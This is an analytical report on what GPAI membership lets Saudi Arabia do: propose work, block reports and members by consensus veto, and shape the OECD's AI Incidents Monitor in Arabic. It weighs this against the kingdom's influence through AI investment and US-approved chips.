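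Freedom House's 2025 survey of internet freedom is more independent but less specific to AI. Its researchers answer 21 questions about each country, worth up to 25 points for access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for violations of users' rights. The scores rest on expert judgement and cannot show whether a particular AI system is fair, but they are directly relevant to privacy and free expression, which the OECD's second principle covers. Saudi Arabia scored zero, the lowest possible score, on both surveillance and punishment for online activity, so it seems unlikely to meet that principle.

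The Dutch government, also a GPAI member, has broken these principles too. In 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on childcare benefit applicants. The tax administration had used applicants' nationality in a system that automatically selected applications as risky. This was a serious failure of fairness in a wealthy democracy with strong privacy law. The Dutch public knows about it partly because a regulator outside the tax administration investigated the state, fined it and published the result. SDAIA is not independent enough to do the same in Saudi Arabia, and it probably lacks the legal power.

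## How much influence GPAI membership gives

Membership gives Saudi Arabia a modest say in what GPAI publishes. It can propose work, comment on drafts and nominate experts, but it needs the agreement of 45 other countries to get a report approved. Its power to block is stronger, because it can stop a report or a new member on its own.

### What a member can do

Under the 2024 concept note from GPAI, Saudi Arabia can take part in the partnership's work in five main ways.

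| Where | What Saudi Arabia can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Send a minister to discuss GPAI's direction and agree declarations | Normally meets once a year, and mostly endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Plenary | Help decide the work programme, budget, publications and new members | Needs consensus for every decision |
| Steering Group | Seek a place, then help prepare agendas and proposals between plenaries | Cannot make decisions |
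| Expert community | Nominate people to its working groups | Has over 500 experts, and the secretariat can invite more |
| National AI institutes | Name a research body to help run projects | Saudi Arabia must fund the institute itself |

A seat on the Steering Group would help Saudi Arabia most with starting new projects, because the group's members can put projects on the agenda. The group also comments on report outlines before the Plenary does. The Plenary chooses the group at its last meeting each year. The concept note proposed an interim group for late 2024 of 15 countries and the European Union, including India and Serbia, which are not OECD members. The OECD's GPAI page does not list the group's current members, so it is unclear whether Saudi Arabia is one of them.

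Saudi Arabia could also seek to chair GPAI. The Plenary picks one or two chairs a year by consensus, and they lead all three bodies. Countries outside the OECD have a realistic chance, since Singapore shares the role with South Korea in 2026, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. The chair normally pays for the Council meeting, at home or in Paris, which Saudi Arabia could easily afford. But a meeting in Riyadh would revive the dispute that arose over the 2024 Internet Governance Forum about whether the government's critics can safely attend.

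Money could bring some informal influence. The eight members outside the OECD contribute only EUR 160,000 a year in total if they all pay the standard fee, but the concept note also allows voluntary contributions to specific projects. A rich member could therefore make its preferred project much easier to carry out, though the Plenary would still have to approve anything published in GPAI's name.

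"Equal footing" has limits, however. GPAI approves its own budget, but that budget then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, on which Saudi Arabia has no vote. The OECD's members adopted the OECD AI Principles, and the concept note gives GPAI no power to amend them. Saudi Arabia can therefore influence advice on applying the Principles much more easily than it can influence the Principles themselves.

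### How a Saudi proposal would become a GPAI report

Suppose SDAIA wanted GPAI to publish a report on how safely AI systems work in Arabic, including its spoken dialects. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Arabic, so other governments would have reason to be interested. The concept note sets out how such a report would get from an idea to publication:

1. SDAIA would need to get the subject into GPAI's programme of work, which the Plenary approves. It could raise the idea there, or in the Steering Group if it had a place.
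2. The secretariat would draft an outline with experts on the subject. Some could be Saudi nominees, but experts from other countries would contribute too.
3. The Steering Group would comment on the outline, and then the Plenary would.
4. The secretariat would write the full report, again in consultation with the experts.
5. Delegates would receive the report three weeks before a plenary. They could ask for changes or approve it by consensus, at the meeting or later in writing. They would also have to declassify it, which allows the secretariat to make it public.
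6. The OECD would publish the report on GPAI's web page with both organisations' logos.

SDAIA would have the most influence at the outline stage, when it could still affect which dialects and risks the report covered. After that, it would be commenting on the secretariat's draft alongside many governments.

SDAIA would also have an interest in the findings because it developed ALLaM, an Arabic language model. Ajel's *Saudi Arabia Affirms Commitment to Ethical and Responsible AI Development* reports that SDAIA's chief strategy officer has described the model as one of the best in the world. If the report recommended a particular test for Arabic models, that choice could help or hurt ALLaM. Other members would be sensible to ask for experts with no connection to SDAIA.

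The hardest argument would probably be about speech. Another government might want a chapter on how software that moderates Arabic posts removes legitimate political criticism. Saudi Arabia could object, and because either government could refuse to approve the report, they would have to agree on softer wording or abandon it. The most likely result is a useful technical paper with little about censorship.

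Experts whose project is not in the official programme can still publish under a separate brand that shows a link to GPAI without implying that its members approved the work. Members have three weeks to comment on a proposed project of this kind, and GPAI's budget does not fund it. A Saudi institute with its own funding could therefore start an Arabic testing project fairly quickly, though the results would carry less authority.

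### What Saudi Arabia can block

The most substantial formal power that Saudi Arabia gained by joining is the veto, which lets it prevent a decision. Before joining, it could speak at a plenary as a guest if members invited it.

If a GPAI paper on facial recognition in crowds used the Hajj as an example and criticised the lack of public information about Saudi cameras, Saudi Arabia could object until the passage was removed. It could do the same with a general recommendation that police get a judge's permission before searching such footage, even if the paper never mentioned the country.

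Governments may not need to use this power openly. Officials who want all 46 countries to approve a paper have a reason to leave out examples that would annoy any of them. Outsiders would see only the final text, so they could not tell what the secretariat had left out. This is the main way that Saudi membership could weaken GPAI's work on human rights.

The same rule prevents Saudi Arabia from removing human rights from GPAI's agreed positions or making the partnership endorse its view of "cultural context" over another member's objection. A member can also disagree without blocking a text, as one delegation did in Belgrade in 2024 when it recorded a reservation about the word "gender". A government that often vetoed papers would soon find others less willing to support its proposals.

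Because GPAI admits members by consensus, Saudi Arabia also has a say over who joins next. If Egypt or the United Arab Emirates applied, Saudi Arabia could block the application and remain the only Arab member. That would contradict its stated aim of bringing the region into AI governance, and there is no evidence that it has opposed anyone. But GPAI keeps applications confidential, so a private objection might never become known.

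The veto does not cover everything that OECD staff write. The OECD's recent posts on how companies manage AI risk carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and may not reflect the views of GPAI or its members. Staff can presumably publish such posts without the Plenary's approval, so they have some room to report findings that a government dislikes.

### The case that GPAI is too weak to matter

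A veto over GPAI's papers gives a member little influence if nobody reads them. GPAI's outputs also do not bind any government or company, and a country can ignore a report it helped approve.

*A new institution for governing AI?*, a 2024 Brookings Institution paper, found that GPAI had struggled early on with its structure, budget and mission.

Canada and France designed GPAI around research centres in Montreal and Paris, which organised almost all of the substantive work. Other members had little sense of ownership and felt that the two founders were in control. The structure also made funding difficult, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and staff turnover was high as a result. Brookings estimated that a new international body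 of this kind needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The disagreement over GPAI's mission was more fundamental. Experts joined because they expected to recommend AI policies. Governments, including the United States and some large European countries, wanted to keep policymaking for themselves and have GPAI produce practical tools. This frustrated the experts and led to what Brookings called "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD was producing a definition of AI, a system for classifying it and early work on tracking incidents.

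This is strong criticism of the GPAI that existed from 2020 to 2024, but Saudi Arabia joined a different organisation. The 2024 merger moved most of the funding into the OECD's core budget and moved responsibility for carrying out the work from two national centres to the secretariat. Brookings predicted, only two months after the merger, that these changes would solve the old problems.

The merger did not make GPAI's work binding, and it may have made agreement harder. Brookings argued that small groups of like-minded governments can move fast and avoid "gridlock or diluted recommendations". The merger increased the partnership from 29 countries to 44, and any of the 46 current members can hold up a decision. Adding a government that disagrees with most of the others about free expression increases the risk that decisions will be held up.

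Still, a non-binding text can matter if lawmakers copy it. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in terms very close to the OECD's. A government that helped write such a definition would have influenced rules far beyond its borders. The OECD wrote this one before the merger and before Saudi Arabia joined, so it is evidence of what the organisation's work can achieve, but not of Saudi influence.

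### What the partnership has produced since 2024

The clearest recent example of uptake is a reporting system for companies and other organisations that work with advanced AI. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers, known as the Hiroshima code, which recommends 11 actions. The G7 then asked the OECD for a way to show what organisations were doing to follow the code, and the OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025. Participants answer questions on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes their answers.

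The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* says organisations published 25 reports in 2025. The OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting scheme in late May 2026, and organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September. That is a clear increase, though the new version is also open to a broader range of participants, including small firms. Thirty-one is still tiny compared with the number of organisations that develop or use advanced AI.

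The answers give governments information they would otherwise struggle to collect. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. This gap is worrying because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do much more damage than the same model answering questions.

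A weakness of the reports is that organisations describe themselves. A company can leave out its failures, and one with poor practices can decline to take part. The framework is good for comparing what organisations claim to do, but it does not verify that they do it.

GPAI deserves only part of the credit. The G7 commissioned the framework, and the OECD launched it a year before Saudi Arabia joined. According to the OECD, GPAI's ministers made it one of their priorities in February 2026 and called for wider participation and a more usable system. The new version followed three months later. Saudi Arabia was a member by then but had very little time to influence the design.

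Countries can also take part in the Hiroshima process without joining GPAI. Brookings counted 53 countries in a wider group of supporters in 2024, including the United Arab Emirates, which has not joined GPAI. Companies submit their own reports, so Humain could send one without waiting for the Saudi government. A detailed report on how Humain handles requests to censor its Arabic model would be more informative than most of what Saudi officials have said about responsible AI.

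Sceptics are right that GPAI cannot make anyone do anything, but its work does have users. Membership gives Saudi Arabia influence over a source of information and advice that governments and companies can choose to use.

### What Saudi Arabia has done as a member

Saudi Arabia was speaking at GPAI meetings before it joined. SDAIA's chief strategy officer, Abdullah Alkhodairi, attended the fourth plenary in Paris on 12 and 13 November 2025. Ajel reported that he presented the kingdom's achievements, including ten regulatory frameworks for AI, a training programme for over a million people and the creation of Humain. He also said that women's participation in the labour market had risen to 36%.

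The kingdom's first plenary as a member took place in the same city from 9 to 11 June 2026. Rehab Alarfaj of SDAIA joined discussions on AI governance, the implementation of the OECD AI Principles and GPAI's future direction, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. She asked for practical tools suited to different countries and wanted the principles to remain "globally consistent and locally applicable". Her request for tools was more useful to the partnership than Alkhodairi's list of achievements, because other members could act on it.

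Saudi Arabia made a cautious start. Many members would support practical tools, and GPAI was already developing a policy toolkit before Saudi Arabia joined. The Saudi Press Agency's report of the meeting does not mention a specific Saudi project, an offer of money or a position on a disputed text. GPAI's discussions are mostly private, so Alarfaj may have done more than the agency reported.

Little else is public about Saudi Arabia's activity in GPAI. The OECD's database lists Saudi policies with a 2026 start date, including the Responsible AI Policy and a set of principles on misleading content and deepfakes. But Saudi Arabia was already contributing to the database before it joined GPAI. There appears to be no public record of which experts it has nominated to GPAI since joining, or whether it has named a national AI institute.

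GPAI's rules require at least two plenaries a year, so another was due by the end of 2026. No public account of one seems to have appeared by early December. The last plenary of the year matters more than most for a new member, because the Plenary then chooses the next year's chairs and Steering Group. A Saudi seat on the Steering Group would be the first good sign that the country wants to shape GPAI's work.

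Saudi officials have been more visible elsewhere. In July 2026 the kingdom took part in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Saudi news site Al-Mowaten (2026) presented as further evidence of its leadership. SDAIA then hosted UNESCO's ethics forum in September. The OECD (2026) had sent its own suggestions to the UN dialogue in a paper dated 29 June, so Saudi Arabia can now make the same argument in the UN talks and in GPAI, whose secretariat advises those talks.

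### The AI Incidents Monitor in Arabic

The best test of what Saudi cooperation has achieved is an agreement that predates Saudi Arabia's accession. SDAIA and the OECD signed a memorandum on 10 September 2024, during the Global AI Summit in Riyadh, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2024). They agreed to use the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor to track data in Arabic, and SDAIA promised to work with local organisations so that more incidents in the region would be reported.

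The monitor is a public website that collects news about harm from AI. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines two main types of event. In an incident, an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The monitor is mostly automated. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. One of OpenAI's smaller language models removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents or hazards. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the monitor gives the event the most common classification among them. Another model writes the summary and checks for duplicates.

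The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which is still labelled "beta", listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards by November 2026, with the newest entries dated 10 November. The total is not a count of people harmed by AI. One recent entry concerns a privacy breach in which a South Korean official uploaded photos of 189 people to ChatGPT. Others cover Norway's limits on new data centres and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts, both of which the software classed as hazards.

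Researchers use the data. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, to find which are getting more or less coverage. In a 2026 conference presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, the monitor's developers described it as "widely utilized" by policymakers and researchers, but they have an interest in saying so, and the summary of their talk includes no user numbers.

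It is much less clear whether the Arabic part exists. Saudi Gazette reported that the two had launched an Arabic-language observatory at the 2024 summit. This may be the same project, since Okaz described the observatory as one for AI risks. But the OECD doesn't mention Arabic sources or SDAIA when it describes how the monitor works. In February 2026, 17 months after the memorandum, Alghamdi still described extending risk monitoring to the Middle East as an aim, according to Zawya.

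The latest entries also suggest little coverage of the region. Of 20 entries dated 9 and 10 November 2026, three concerned Australia and three South Korea, but none concerned an Arab country. Two days is a small sample, and a search of the whole database might find more coverage. Event Registry may also collect some Arabic articles already. Most likely, the two sides announced a launch in 2024 and have yet to finish the work, though a separate Arabic service could be running with little publicity.

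Even a complete Arabic version of the monitor would be likely to miss wrongdoing by the Saudi state, because it relies on news reports and Saudi journalists take a great risk if they accuse the state. A newspaper in Riyadh could report that criminals had used a deepfake to rob a bank customer. It would be far less likely to report that police had used facial recognition to find a dissident, although this would count as an incident under the OECD's definition if it violated human rights. The kingdom could therefore appear to have many AI problems caused by fraudsters and almost none caused by its government.

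It would help that the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and wants to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Direct submissions would be most useful for Saudi Arabia if people could make them anonymously and from abroad. SDAIA could also help by publishing its data protection decisions with the violators' names, at least where an AI system was involved. None of these changes would depend on Saudi Arabia's membership of GPAI.

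### Influence through investment and computing power

Saudi Arabia has far more influence over AI through its money than through GPAI. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report ranks the kingdom among the top ten countries for private investment in AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026). Companies operating there have raised $9.1 billion for AI, far more than GPAI's annual fee.

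The state also has direct control over some of the technology. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, which is building data centres and language models. If Humain's models became popular across the Arab world, its decisions about which political questions they answer would affect users immediately. A GPAI paper on the same subject would have to pass through the Plenary, and would affect users only if someone then acted on it.

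Saudi Arabia's computing power, however, depends on the United States. American companies design the most advanced AI chips, and Saudi Arabia needs US permission to import them. The two countries signed a strategic partnership on AI in November 2025. The US Commerce Department then authorised Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The United States can refuse to approve Humain's next order, so these requirements can constrain how the company uses its data centres in a way that GPAI publications cannot.

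Saudi Arabia can use its money and chips to build AI systems and attract foreign companies, but these don't give it a vote on which countries join GPAI or what GPAI's reports recommend. Membership provides both votes for EUR 20,000 a year, a very small expense for a government that already has the money to invest in AI.
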